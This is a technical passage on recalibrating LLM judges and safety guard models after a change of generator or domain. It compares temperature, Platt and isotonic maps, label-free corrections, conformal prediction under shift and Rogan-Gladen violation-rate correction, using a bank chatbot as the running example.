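Afrin and Shihab compared all four maps in their audit of judges that score whether an answer is correct. For fitting, they used 24 labels from each source domain and 16 from each target domain. They also fitted a temperature on the seven other domains together, using 168 labels and none from the target. For the eight small judges, the table shows the average change in Brier score relative to the raw scores, measured on another 24 questions from the target domain, and the share of transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse.

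| Map | Change in Brier score, first generator | Made worse | Change in Brier score, second generator | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from one source domain | −0.147 | 13% | −0.143 | 8% |
| Platt from one source domain | −0.052 | 34% | −0.058 | 24% |
| Beta from one source domain | −0.046 | 34% | −0.051 | 25% |
| Isotonic from one source domain | −0.078 | 33% | −0.113 | 22% |
| Temperature from seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | −0.152 | 9% |
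| Temperature from 16 target labels | −0.171 | 9% | −0.155 | 5% |
| Platt from 16 target labels | −0.136 | 12% | −0.102 | 11% |

Temperature scaling worked better than the more flexible maps whether the labels came from the source or the target. Fitting on 16 target labels gave about the same average improvement as fitting on 168 labels from elsewhere, and made about half as many transfers worse. Afrin and Shihab repeated the analysis with ten random splits of the questions, and temperature scaling on target labels was best or tied for best in every split.

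Platt scaling transferred badly, probably because its intercept carried over the source domain's base rate. A map fitted in a domain where the generator gets 90% of questions right has an average prediction of 0.9 there, and it will tend to give probabilities that are far too high in a domain where the generator gets 30% right. In 20% of the source fits, the slope was almost zero, so the map gave nearly the same probability to every answer, whatever the judge's score. Temperature scaling has no intercept, so it can't carry over the wrong base rate in this way.

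Temperature scaling fitted on target labels lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, which is hardly better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5. These judges were so overconfident and ranked answers so weakly that just pulling every score towards the middle could improve the Brier score a great deal. The audit is good evidence that temperature scaling limits the damage from a bad judge, but weaker evidence that it produces useful probabilities.

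Borrowed maps did more harm to stronger judges, whose raw probabilities were better. For the four newer open judges, a Platt map from one source domain worsened the Brier score by 0.018 on average and did harm in 55% of transfers, while a Platt map fitted on 16 target labels improved it by 0.118. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the borrowed Platt map worsened the Brier score by 0.052, while the one fitted on target labels improved it by the same amount and never did harm. The Claude result covers only one judge in eight domains, but it is plausible that a map from the wrong domain is more likely to do harm when the raw probabilities are better.

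Afrin and Shihab fitted new maps on the second generator's own answers. Their results show that the comparison between maps holds up with different answers, but not what happens when an operator fits a map on one generator and uses it on another. The audit also used correctness judgments, where right and wrong answers are both common. If violations were rare, 16 random labels would often include none.

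### One temperature carried between safety datasets

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models, which serve as safety judges. For each guard, they fitted one temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 user prompts, and reused it on four benchmarks of model responses. Average ECE fell for eight of the nine guards, but by no more than 3.3 points. It fell from 22.7% to 19.4% for Llama-Guard and from 18.8% to 18.3% for WildGuard.

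The exception was MD-Judge, whose ECE rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. It had been the best calibrated of the nine, and Liu and colleagues list it among the few that don't tend to be overconfident. A temperature fitted on one dataset helps on another when the judge is overconfident on both, but otherwise it can introduce new error.

The averages also hide cases where the effect reversed. The same temperature reduced Llama-Guard 2's ECE from 24.9% to 14.1% on HarmBench's ordinary requests but raised it from 12.8% to 13.6% on WildGuardMix. In the jailbreak test, the differences between generators largely remained. The XSTest temperature lowered average ECE there by 0.2 to 2.7 points for eight guards but again raised it for MD-Judge.

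Labels from the target dataset worked better. Liu and colleagues also fitted a temperature for three Llama-Guard models on 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on WildGuardMix's test responses.

| Guard model | Raw | Temperature from XSTest (450 labels) | Temperature from WildGuardMix (100 labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 14.2% | 14.0% | 11.6% |
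| Llama-Guard 2 | 12.8% | 13.6% | 9.8% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 11.1% | 13.0% | 8.6% |

Hu found much larger gains by fitting one temperature per model on half of the *Safety-Flag* items and testing on the other half. This cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The six models were more overconfident to begin with, and their best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0. (A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.95 into 0.58.) The two halves also came from the same seven benchmarks in the same proportions, which is the most favourable case for any map. An operator who fits a temperature on a public benchmark and uses it on live traffic should expect something closer to the XSTest results.

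In Shen's figures, the best temperature varies widely between tasks. Qwen2.5-7B needed a temperature of 0.97 on science questions, which is almost no correction, and 8.94 on questions designed to exploit common misconceptions. Excluding the eight combinations of model and task in which the search hit its limit, the average ECE was 0.157 with a single temperature for all models and tasks, 0.155 with one per task, and 0.072 with one for each combination. If judges behave similarly, the bank needs a separate temperature for each judge in each domain.

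### What changes with more labels

The audit's case for temperature scaling doesn't hold when labels from the target are plentiful. With 200 labels per task, Platt scaling had a lower ECE than temperature scaling in 15 of Shen's 22 combinations. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE in six, by at most 0.019. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), which had larger fitting sets, temperature scaling did even worse relative to Platt scaling, with an ECE up to 0.19 higher. Replacing Platt scaling with isotonic regression, or with a table of observed rates for each range of scores, changed ECE by only 0.01 to 0.03. Both studies calibrated models' confidence in their own work.

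So the results don't really conflict. Temperature scaling does well when the labels are very few or come from the wrong distribution, because it has only one parameter to misfit. Platt scaling does well once there are enough target labels to estimate its intercept, and with more labels than that, using a more flexible map instead seems to make little difference.

Evidence from current judges supports this, although it concerns quality ratings. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on four judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, that rated text from 1 to 5. Fourteen of the methods gave a statistically significant improvement over the raw ratings, and success depended most on the dataset. The best method overall adjusts the judge's ratings until their distribution matches that of the human ratings. It wouldn't suit a compliance judge, because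 with yes/no labels it would turn the highest scores into 1 and all the others into 0, which gives a count of flags but no probabilities.

A shared map can also change how generators compare. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert ratings to fit isotonic maps for a jury of three language models that scored medical diagnoses. The gap between the best and worst diagnosing models shrank from 29% to 13%. The jury's average error was zero after fitting, but isotonic regression guarantees this only across all the ratings, not for each diagnosing model, so the calibrated scores could still be too high for one model and too low for another.

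Trying several types of map also uses up labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that an operator has to divide a fixed number of labels between fitting the candidates and choosing among them. It also finds that, on current benchmarks, simple ways of combining judges' scores often capture most of the useful signal. With 50 labels, the bank would do better to pick one type of map in advance and fit it with all 50 than to hold back 15 or 20 for choosing among several types.

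### A new map needs a new threshold

Better probabilities can lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays the same. Suppose the bank blocks answers with a raw score above 0.8 and then installs the Platt map with a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of −1. A raw score of 0.8 becomes 0.42, and only raw scores above 0.99 still reach 0.8. Most of the answers the bank used to block would get through. To keep its old decisions, the bank would have to lower the threshold to 0.42.

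Afrin and Shihab measured this effect with a rule that accepted answers scoring at least 0.5 and withheld the rest. A Platt map fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 0.5, which cut the share of accepted answers from 74% to 37% and raised the average decision loss from 0.507 to 0.728. An accurate map with a threshold that matched the decision losses couldn't have raised the average loss. Either the map was wrong for the new domain or 0.5 was the wrong threshold, and the published figures don't show which.

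Temperature scaling is safer here only at a threshold of 0.5, because it keeps every score on the same side of 0.5. This is why Hu found that it changed none of the models' flags. At a threshold of 0.8, a temperature of 2 would remove the flag from every answer with a raw score between 0.8 and 0.94.

An increasing map preserves the order of the scores, so the bank could block the same answers without the map by moving the raw threshold. The map lets the bank choose that threshold from the costs. For example, its cost-based threshold of 0.1 corresponds to a raw score of about 0.08 under this map.

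The benefit of refitting therefore depends on how well the judge's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Shen set thresholds on the science questions to keep errors below 20% and reused them on the misconception questions, where all five models tested exceeded the limit. Fitting a separate temperature for each task beforehand cut Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 percentage points to 0.9, but the threshold then accepted only 35% of its answers instead of 99%. Llama3.1-8B stayed about 30 points over the limit because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

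### Choosing a map by the number of labels

The table gives a reasonable choice when the labels come from the new generator in its actual domain. The boundaries between the rows are inferred. The audit tested with 16 target labels and Shen with 200, and neither involved rule compliance.

| Target labels | Map | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 15 | Temperature fitted on several other domains or generators together | The audit, for domains; inference for generators |
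| About 15 to 100 | Temperature, or an intercept alone if the base rate has clearly changed | The audit, for temperature; inference for the intercept |
| About 100 to 500 | Platt scaling | Shen's results with 200 labels |
| More than about 500 | Platt, beta or isotonic, whichever does best on held-out labels | The code-revision study, for Platt and isotonic; inference for beta |

For a compliance judge, the number of violations probably matters more than the total number of labels. A sample of 200 answers with three violations gives little information about the slope, so the bank should treat it as a small sample. The bank could wait until it has at least 20 violations and 20 compliant answers before fitting a Platt map, though this rule of thumb is again an inference.

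The intercept-only map in the second row keeps the old map $g$ and shifts its log-odds by a single number:

$$g_{new}(s) = \sigma\bigl(\text{logit}(g(s)) + b\bigr)$$

The bank chooses $b$ so that the predictions add up to the number of violations found. In the earlier example with 50 labels, it would lower $b$ until the predictions add up to 9 instead of 15. Like temperature scaling, refitting $b$ alone leaves only one parameter to misfit, but it can also adjust for a change in the base rate, and under pure label shift it is the exact correction. It can't fully correct the predictions if the judge has become worse at telling violations from compliant answers, because that would also require a smaller slope.

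With 50 to 200 labels, the bank can also compromise between keeping the old map and replacing it. It can fit a slope and an intercept to the old map's log-odds, with a penalty like Li's for moving away from a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. With few labels the result stays close to the old map, and as labels accumulate it moves towards a fresh Platt fit. This should work best when the old map rests on many more labels than the bank can now collect, but nobody seems to have tested it on a compliance judge after a change of generator.

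## Recalibrating without new labels

A judge can score thousands of a new chatbot's answers before people have labelled many of them. Several methods adjust an old calibration using only the unlabelled answers. Each method assumes something about what has changed, and the unlabelled answers can sometimes show that the assumption is false but can't confirm it.

### Why every method needs an assumption

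Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee calibration without some assumption about how violations relate to text and scores in the target. In their proof, every answer from the new chatbot has the same text and score. Suppose a quarter of these answers are violations in world A, and three quarters are in world B. Identical answers can get different labels if, for example, labellers disagree about them. The old labels and the new unlabelled answers are the same in both worlds, so any method must return the same probability $q$ in both. Its calibration error is $|q - 1/4|$ in world A and $|q - 3/4|$ in world B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

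The same argument with violation rates of 0 and 1 raises the bound to 1/2, so the worst case is worse than the theorem's bound.

The bank would face this problem if its lawyers tightened the rule. More of the chatbot's answers would count as violations, but the answers and the judge's scores would not change, so the bank could not detect the increase from unlabelled text, however much it collected.

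### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, the old labels are still correct, but they come in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by giving each source output $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

where $p_s(x)$ and $p_t(x)$ are the probabilities of that output in the source and the target. Let $\ell(x, y)$ be the loss, such as the squared error, when the map's prediction for output $x$ meets the label $y$. The average loss on the target is

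$$\mathbb{E}_t[\ell] = \sum_x p_t(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \sum_x p_s(x)\,w(x) \sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\ell(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_s[w\,\ell]$$

The middle step replaces $p_t(x)$ with $w(x)\,p_s(x)$. It requires that $P(y \mid x)$ is the same in the source and the target, and that every output that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. A map that minimises the weighted loss on the source therefore also minimises the ordinary loss on the target.

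In the earlier example of covariate shift, half the source answers that scored 0.7 were short, with a violation rate of 50%, and half were long, with a violation rate of 90%. If the new generator writes only long answers, the long source answers get a weight of 2 and the short ones a weight of 0. The weighted violation rate at 0.7 is then 90%, which is correct for the new generator.

Nobody knows the true weights for real text, so operators estimate them with a classifier that learns to tell source outputs from target outputs. This takes no violation labels. If $c(x)$ is the classifier's probability that $x$ comes from the target, and a share $\rho$ of its training texts came from there, Bayes' rule gives

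$$w(x) = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \cdot \frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}$$

If there are equal numbers of source and target texts, an answer to which the classifier assigns a 0.8 probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

Afrin and Shihab checked this procedure on artificial shifts built from the records of 12 judges of answer correctness. In the test where weighting should matter most, they set the chance of a correct answer to 75% for scores below the median and 25% for scores above it. The source contained mostly high scores and the target mostly low ones. Their Platt maps couldn't slope downwards, so a map fitted on the source gave predictions that were far too low for the target. Its Brier score was 0.324. Estimated weights reduced this to 0.256, and the true weights gave 0.257, so the estimation worked. (The result is still no better than the 0.25 for always answering 0.5, because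 even a well-weighted Platt map has the wrong shape here.)

In a milder test, the mix of scores changed but a Platt map could fit the relation between score and correctness reasonably well. The Brier score was 0.232 without weights and 0.231 with them. Weighting isn't worth the effort when the old map is accurate at every score and only the mix of scores has changed.

On the 448 real transfers between domains, the average Brier score was 0.362 with or without weights. The classifier separated source and target questions almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0, so no source question resembled the target enough to justify extra weight. After clipping and rescaling, the weights were nearly equal. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the domains barely overlap, at least in the words their questions use. The separation may be partly due to overfitting, since the classifier was trained on only about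 40 texts at a time, with thousands of possible words. Either way, the experiment doesn't show whether the covariate-shift assumption was right, because the weights were too similar to have an effect.

If the bank copied this set-up, it would also have the problem that all the weights would be close to 1, because the classifier used only the questions and a new chatbot gets the same questions as the old one. Adding the answers would help only to a point, because chatbots have recognisable styles and a classifier that identifies the new one by its style will again find almost no overlap. Importance weighting is better suited to cases where the chatbot stays the same and customers ask more about one familiar subject and less about another.

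### Correcting for a new base rate

Prior correction assumes label shift, so the only thing that needs replacing in Bayes' rule is the base rate. This moves the log-odds of every score by the same amount:

$$\text{logit}(p_t) = \text{logit}(p_s) + \text{logit}(\pi_t) - \text{logit}(\pi_s)$$

Here $p_s$ is the calibrated probability in the source, $p_t$ is the corrected probability, and $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the source and target base rates. When the base rate falls from 20% to 5%, the correction lowers the probability for a flag from the 69% in the earlier table to 32%.

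The new base rate is unknown without labels. According to *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026), two ways of estimating it dominate. One works backwards from how often the judge flags outputs and how often its flags are known to be wrong. The other, expectation-maximisation (EM), uses the scores themselves:

1. Start with the old base rate as the estimate.
2. Correct every score in the target for the current estimate.
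3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

Suppose the judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 has a map fitted at a base rate of 20%, and a new generator has a true rate of 5%. The judge flags 14% of the new outputs. The old map gives each flagged output a score of 0.69 and each passed output 0.03, so the average over all the new outputs is 12.0%. Correcting the scores for a base rate of 12.0% lowers the average to 9.0%. Repeating the correction with each new average gives 7.5%, then 6.7%, and the estimates eventually settle at 5%.

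This can work very well when the assumptions hold. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports a simulation of text classification with exactly calibrated probabilities, in which EM estimated the base rates almost as accurately as counting the sample's true labels would have. In Afrin and Shihab's test of pure label shift, EM lowered the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214. Knowing the true base rates would have lowered it to 0.173, so EM achieved about a third of that improvement.

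On the real transfers between domains, applying EM to a Platt map from the source domain made the probabilities worse than the raw scores in 49% of transfers, and in 59% for the second generator. The same Platt maps improved the average Brier score by 0.052 without EM, but adding EM made it 0.023 worse than that of the raw scores. Afrin and Shihab take this as a sign that a change of domain isn't label shift. That is probably true, but the correction also had little data, since each map came from 24 source labels and EM used only 16 target scores.

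EM is particularly unreliable with a weak judge. Suppose the judge can't tell violations from other answers at all, and its map gives every answer 0.22 when the source base rate was 0.20. This error of two percentage points multiplies the estimated odds by about 1.13 in each round. After 20 rounds the estimated base rate is 74%, and it keeps rising towards 100%. A fifth of the judges' Platt maps in the audit were close to this case, giving nearly the same probability to every answer.

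*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* proposes an alternative to EM that needs a weaker form of calibration, and it reports better estimates on two image datasets. Another option is to fit a temperature and an intercept on source labels before running EM. Neither method helps if the violations themselves have changed. Isotonic maps often return exactly 0 or 1, and *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* points out that no prior correction can recover a label that already has a probability of zero.

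The bank can at least look for evidence against label shift before relying on it. If the judge flags 90% of violations and 10% of compliant answers, its overall flag rate must lie between 10% and 90% at any base rate. If it flags only 4% of thousands of answers from a new chatbot, something other than the base rate must have changed. A flag rate of 14% fits a base rate of 5%, but it would also fit a higher base rate with violations that are harder to detect.

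Prior correction makes most sense when the generator stays the same but more or fewer people ask for something forbidden. It is riskier when the generator is replaced, because the new one is likely to break the rule in different ways as well as at a different rate.

### Contextual and batch calibration

Two simpler methods are designed to measure and remove a judge's bias towards one verdict. Liu and colleagues tested both on their nine guard models.

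**Contextual calibration** gives the judge a text with no content, such as a single space. It then divides the judge's probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" for each real output by the corresponding probabilities for the blank text, and rescales the results to add up to one. The method assumes that an unbiased judge would rate a blank text as equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

**Batch calibration** uses the judge's average probabilities over a batch of unlabelled target outputs instead of its probabilities for a blank text. It assumes in effect that an unbiased judge would average 50% "unsafe" on the batch. Both methods add a constant to the log-odds, so they are Platt scaling with a slope of 1 and an intercept chosen without labels.

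The table shows the average ECE on four benchmarks of model responses, together with each guard's probability of "safe" for a blank request and a blank response.

| Guard model | "Safe" for blank text | Raw ECE | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard | 73.1% | 22.7% | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Llama-Guard 2 | 99.2% | 23.2% | 30.2% | 23.6% |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 98.8% | 24.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
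| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 29.4% | 26.1% | 19.0% | 23.3% |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 53.1% | 19.4% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| HarmBench-Llama | 98.8% | 28.0% | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | 91.7% | 17.8% | 26.5% | 19.0% |
| MD-Judge | 89.3% | 11.4% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| WildGuard | 77.7% | 18.8% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

Contextual calibration helped two guards and made seven worse. The five guards most confident that a blank text is safe got worse by 6.6 to 21.9 points. A blank text is safe, but the method treats their confidence as bias and corrects for it. For Llama-Guard 2, this multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 124, which raises a score of 0.05 to 0.87. The two guards that improved were less confident, and one of them, Aegis-Guard Defensive, was actually biased, since it rated the blank text as probably unsafe.

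Batch calibration helped five guards and made four worse, mostly by small amounts. Liu and colleagues suspect that differences in base rate caused the failures. On traffic where 5% of answers are violations, an accurate judge has an average score of 0.05, and batch calibration would multiply the judge's odds of a violation by 19. An answer with a 5% chance of being a violation would then get a probability of 50%, so the bank shouldn't use this method on live traffic.

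The results were different for judging user prompts. Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE for five of six guards, though by less than 3 points, and raised it by 9.7 points for the sixth, WildGuard. Batch calibration raised the average ECE for all six. The guards date from 2023 and 2024, but the two methods' assumptions would be just as doubtful for a newer judge.

### Double-centering for several languages

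Mahmood and colleagues propose a label-free correction for a group of judges that score the same items in several languages. It aims to remove the part of a judge's score that is peculiar to that judge in that language. Let $m_{jk}$ be the average score that judge $j$ gives in language $k$, $a_j$ that judge's average over all languages, $r_k$ the average of all the judges in that language, and $m$ the overall average. The method estimates the peculiar part as

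$$d_{jk} = (m_{jk} - r_k) - (a_j - m)$$

and subtracts it from every score that the judge gives in that language. This is called double-centering because it removes both the judge's overall average and the language's overall average before looking at what remains. For two judges and two languages, the average scores might change like this:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A, raw | 60 | 40 |
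| Judge B, raw | 50 | 50 |
| Either judge, corrected | 55 | 45 |

Both judges now score the English items 10 points higher than the Spanish ones. If both score Spanish 10 points too low, the correction leaves that error in place.

Mahmood and colleagues applied the method to the 55 software tasks described earlier. For each language, they ranked the six judges by the scores the judges gave. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. On tasks left out of the estimate, the average tau rose from 0.650 to 0.902. Subtracting $d_{jk}$ pushes the judges into the same order in every language, so a rise was to be expected. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't evidence that the scores became more accurate.

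They also tested five judges on pairs of answers in seven languages, for which human preferences were available. The judges' joint verdict agreed with people 68.7% of the time before the correction and 76.6% after it. This gain is hard to explain, because the corrections within each language add up to zero across the judges. Subtracting them therefore can't change the five-judge average on which the joint verdict was based. Some other step probably produced the gain, perhaps the handling of ties, which counted as disagreement with people.

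A compliance judge would still need a calibration map after this correction, since making judges consistent doesn't turn their scores into probabilities. The method also needs translations of the same items in every language, which real customers don't supply. Zhou, Resck and colleagues, in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, report large language-dependent biases in judges' scores, which can lead to very different acceptance rates across languages under a single threshold. Double-centering can remove only the part of these biases that differs between judges.

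### Keeping an error guarantee under shift

Conformal prediction replaces the single probability with a set of labels. For a compliance judge, the set can be "violation", "compliant" or both, and a set with both labels leaves the case undecided. At a 90% level, the set should contain the true label at least 90% of the time.

The method keeps or drops a label by comparing its misfit on the new output with the misfits of the true labels on the source outputs. A label's misfit is one minus the probability the judge gives it. If the judge gives a violation a probability of 0.2, "violation" has a misfit of 0.8 and "compliant" a misfit of 0.2. With 99 labelled source outputs, the method keeps a label if at least 10 of their true labels had a misfit as large or larger.

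This counting rule treats every source output as equally relevant, which is why such guarantees can fail after a shift, as Badshah and colleagues found when they moved cut-offs from an easy benchmark to harder ones. Weighted conformal prediction uses importance weights in the count. If $e_i$ is the misfit of source output $i$ with its true label, and $e(x, y)$ is the misfit of label $y$ for the new output $x$, the method keeps $y$ when

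$$\frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{e_i \ge e(x, y)\}}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate, here 0.1, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, this is the ordinary count.

The method works when covariate shift is the only change. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) tested it on models that predict a robot's movements, with a shift constructed to satisfy this assumption. Without weights, coverage fell from 90.2% to 55.0% as the shift grew. At a strong shift, weights from a classifier recovered 35.9 percentage points of coverage, but the prediction intervals became wider because the calibration depended mostly on a few heavily weighted outputs.

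#### RoWCI: weighting on fewer features

For judges, the obstacle is again that a classifier can almost always tell two collections of text apart. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026) describes a method called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI). It converts each output into a short list of features that help explain the judge's errors, and computes the weights from those features instead of the full text. For the bank, the features might be the judge's score, the subject of the question and whether the answer names a financial product. A new chatbot's style would then no longer make its answers look completely unlike the old ones.

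This makes overlap more likely, but it requires the stronger assumption that outputs with the same features have the same chance of violation in the source and the target. If the new chatbot recommends funds without naming them, and no feature captures this, the chance of violation will change and the weights won't correct for it. Using fewer features increases overlap but makes this kind of failure more likely.

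Noh and colleagues tested RoWCI on changes of generator, response policy and topic, and report that its coverage was closer to the target level than that of the alternatives. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) gives some figures for an adapted version, used while training a model, so that the generator changed slightly with every update. They used labelled responses from the original model as the source data and recalculated the weights at each step from new unlabelled responses.

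In their toy task, the small model GPT-2 picked one of ten words and earned a reward between 0 and 1. The adapted version predicted a range for the reward at a 90% level. The range contained the true reward about 93% of the time and averaged 0.36 to 0.43 wide, depending on the training method. That is a good result for a changing generator, but the features described the chosen words and no language-model judge was involved. All the training methods also used the weights, so the experiment doesn't show what coverage would have been without them.

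#### CS-WCP: when only the traffic mix changes

*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) makes the simpler assumption that traffic falls into known groups, such as savings, loans and mortgages, and that only the groups' shares change. The correct weight for a group is then its share of the target divided by its share of the source. An operator can estimate this ratio by counting unlabelled outputs.

Counts from limited samples are uncertain, so CS-WCP computes a confidence interval for each share. Suppose mortgages made up between 10% and 14% of the source and make up between 25% and 31% of the target. The weight then lies between 25/14, or about 1.8, and 31/10, or 3.1. CS-WCP keeps a label if any combination of weights within these ranges would keep it. The resulting coverage is at least

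$$1 - \alpha - \delta_w - \tau_A - \kappa$$

where $\delta_w$ is the permitted chance that some interval misses the true share. The term $\tau_A$ measures changes in the mix of outputs within groups, and $\kappa$ measures changes in the chance that a given output has each label. Unlabelled data can't show that $\tau_A$ and $\kappa$ are small.

If the groups are generators, CS-WCP can't handle a new generator, because the source contains none of its outputs. The bank could group by subject instead, but it would then have to assume that the new chatbot answers mortgage questions just as the old one did.

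Shihab and Afrin tested eight small judges of answer correctness. They constructed 336 transfers in which only the mix of groups changed. In most of these, the groups were three generators, one supplying 60% of the answers and the others 20% each. Another 336 transfers were between real tasks. In the table, a transfer fails if the sets contained the true label less than 90% of the time, and "labels" is the average number of labels in a set.

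| Method | Constructed: coverage | Failures | Labels | Real tasks: coverage | Failures | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal, 90% level | 95.4% | 44 | 1.65 | 88.2% | 128 | 1.61 |
| Ordinary conformal, 92.5% level | 97.1% | 16 | 1.74 | 89.8% | 110 | 1.65 |
| Ordinary conformal, 98% level | 99.1% | 1 | 1.86 | 97.1% | 31 | 1.88 |
| CS-WCP, 90% level | 97.3% | 13 | 1.74 | 96.2% | 48 | 1.87 |

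CS-WCP had far fewer failures than ordinary conformal prediction at the same level, mainly because it kept more labels. On the real tasks, it gave a single verdict for only about 13% of answers. Ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level produced sets of about the same size, with slightly more failures on the constructed transfers (16 against 13) and fewer on the real tasks (31 against 48). But an operator wouldn't know in advance how strict to be, whereas CS-WCP uses the counts to determine how conservative its sets should be.

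Shihab and Afrin also prove a version of the impossibility result for sets. The same unlabelled data could come from a world where every output is a violation or from one where every output is compliant. A method that guarantees 90% coverage in both worlds must include each label at least 90% of the time, so its sets contain at least 1.8 labels on average. At the 96.2% coverage that CS-WCP reached on real tasks, the minimum would be 1.92 labels. CS-WCP's sets averaged 1.87, so its assumption about traffic groups helped very little on those tasks.

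Labels can also expose a failed assumption. Using 120 labelled source outputs and 120 labelled target outputs per transfer, Shihab and Afrin detected changes beyond the group mix in 71 of 336 real-task transfers. They detected none in the constructed transfers, where they had at most 30 source labels and 30 target labels. The bank would need only 16 target labels to fit a temperature. In Afrin and Shihab's audit, this lowered the Brier score more than either label-free correction they tried.

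## Correcting violation rates and comparing generators

Before replacing its chatbot, the bank wants to know which candidate breaks the rule less often. The share of answers that the judge flags can differ from the true violation rate, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed violations. The judge in the earlier examples, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, flags 14% of answers when only 5% are violations.

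The error can be much larger. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses a group of judges that misses 16.4% of harmful responses and flags 37.9% of safe ones. A model that never gave a harmful response would therefore have a measured violation rate of about 38%. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference to cancel some of the error, but the paper warns that the error may differ between systems.

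### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Let $\pi$ be the true violation rate, $f$ the share of outputs that the judge flags, and $Se$ and $Sp$ its sensitivity and specificity. The judge flags a share $Se$ of the violations and a share $1 - Sp$ of the compliant outputs, so

$$f = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi) = J\,\pi + (1 - Sp)$$

where $J = Se + Sp - 1$ is Youden's J. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi = \frac{f + Sp - 1}{J}$$

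Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. For the judge that flags 14%, it gives (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 0.05, the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction still works when the base rate changes, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Averaging the probabilities from an old calibration map doesn't have this advantage. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge of answer correctness, varied the share of correct answers in the labelled data from 25% to 75%, and kept it at 50% in the target. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout.

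In that simulation, the judge's error rates were constant by design. Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real preferences between chatbot answers, where it removed most of the bias for six models. But the labels in that test came from the same comparisons as the evaluation data, so it didn't show whether error rates measured on one generator apply to another. They acknowledge that response length, style or the type of prompt could change those rates.

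The correction also makes the estimate less precise. With $n$ judged outputs, $m_1$ labelled violations and $m_0$ labelled compliant outputs, the squared standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \frac{\pi^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

Suppose the bank has the judge score 10,000 answers and measures the judge's error rates on 100 violations and 100 compliant answers. The 95% interval is then 5% plus or minus 7 percentage points. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity term. If the bank instead ignored the judge and had people label 200 randomly chosen answers, the margin would be about 3 points.

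Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than an estimate from the labels alone. If the judge has sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 and unlimited outputs to score, the true violation rate must be between about 17% and 83%. Most chatbots break a given rule less than 17% of the time, so the bank's main reason to use Rogan-Gladen is that it might let the bank reuse its old labels for a new chatbot.

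The formula can also fail outright. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a judge that checks whether recommended products exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of customer-service agents, the judge flagged nothing in one dataset, so no correction could recover the violation rate from its flags.

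### How a shared correction can reverse a comparison

Suppose the bank measured its judge's sensitivity and specificity on generator A and now uses them to correct the violation rate for generator B. B breaks the rule more often than A, but its violations are subtler, so the judge catches only 60% of them.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| True violation rate | 8% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 0.9 | 0.6 |
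| Specificity | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Share flagged | 16.4% | 15.0% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 8.0% | 6.25% |
| Corrected with each generator's own error rates | 8.0% | 10.0% |

With the shared correction, the bank would choose B, the worse generator.

A shared correction can't repair a wrong ranking. When both generators have the same $Se$ and $Sp$ in the formula, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected difference is

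$$\pi_A - \pi_B = \frac{f_A - f_B}{J}$$

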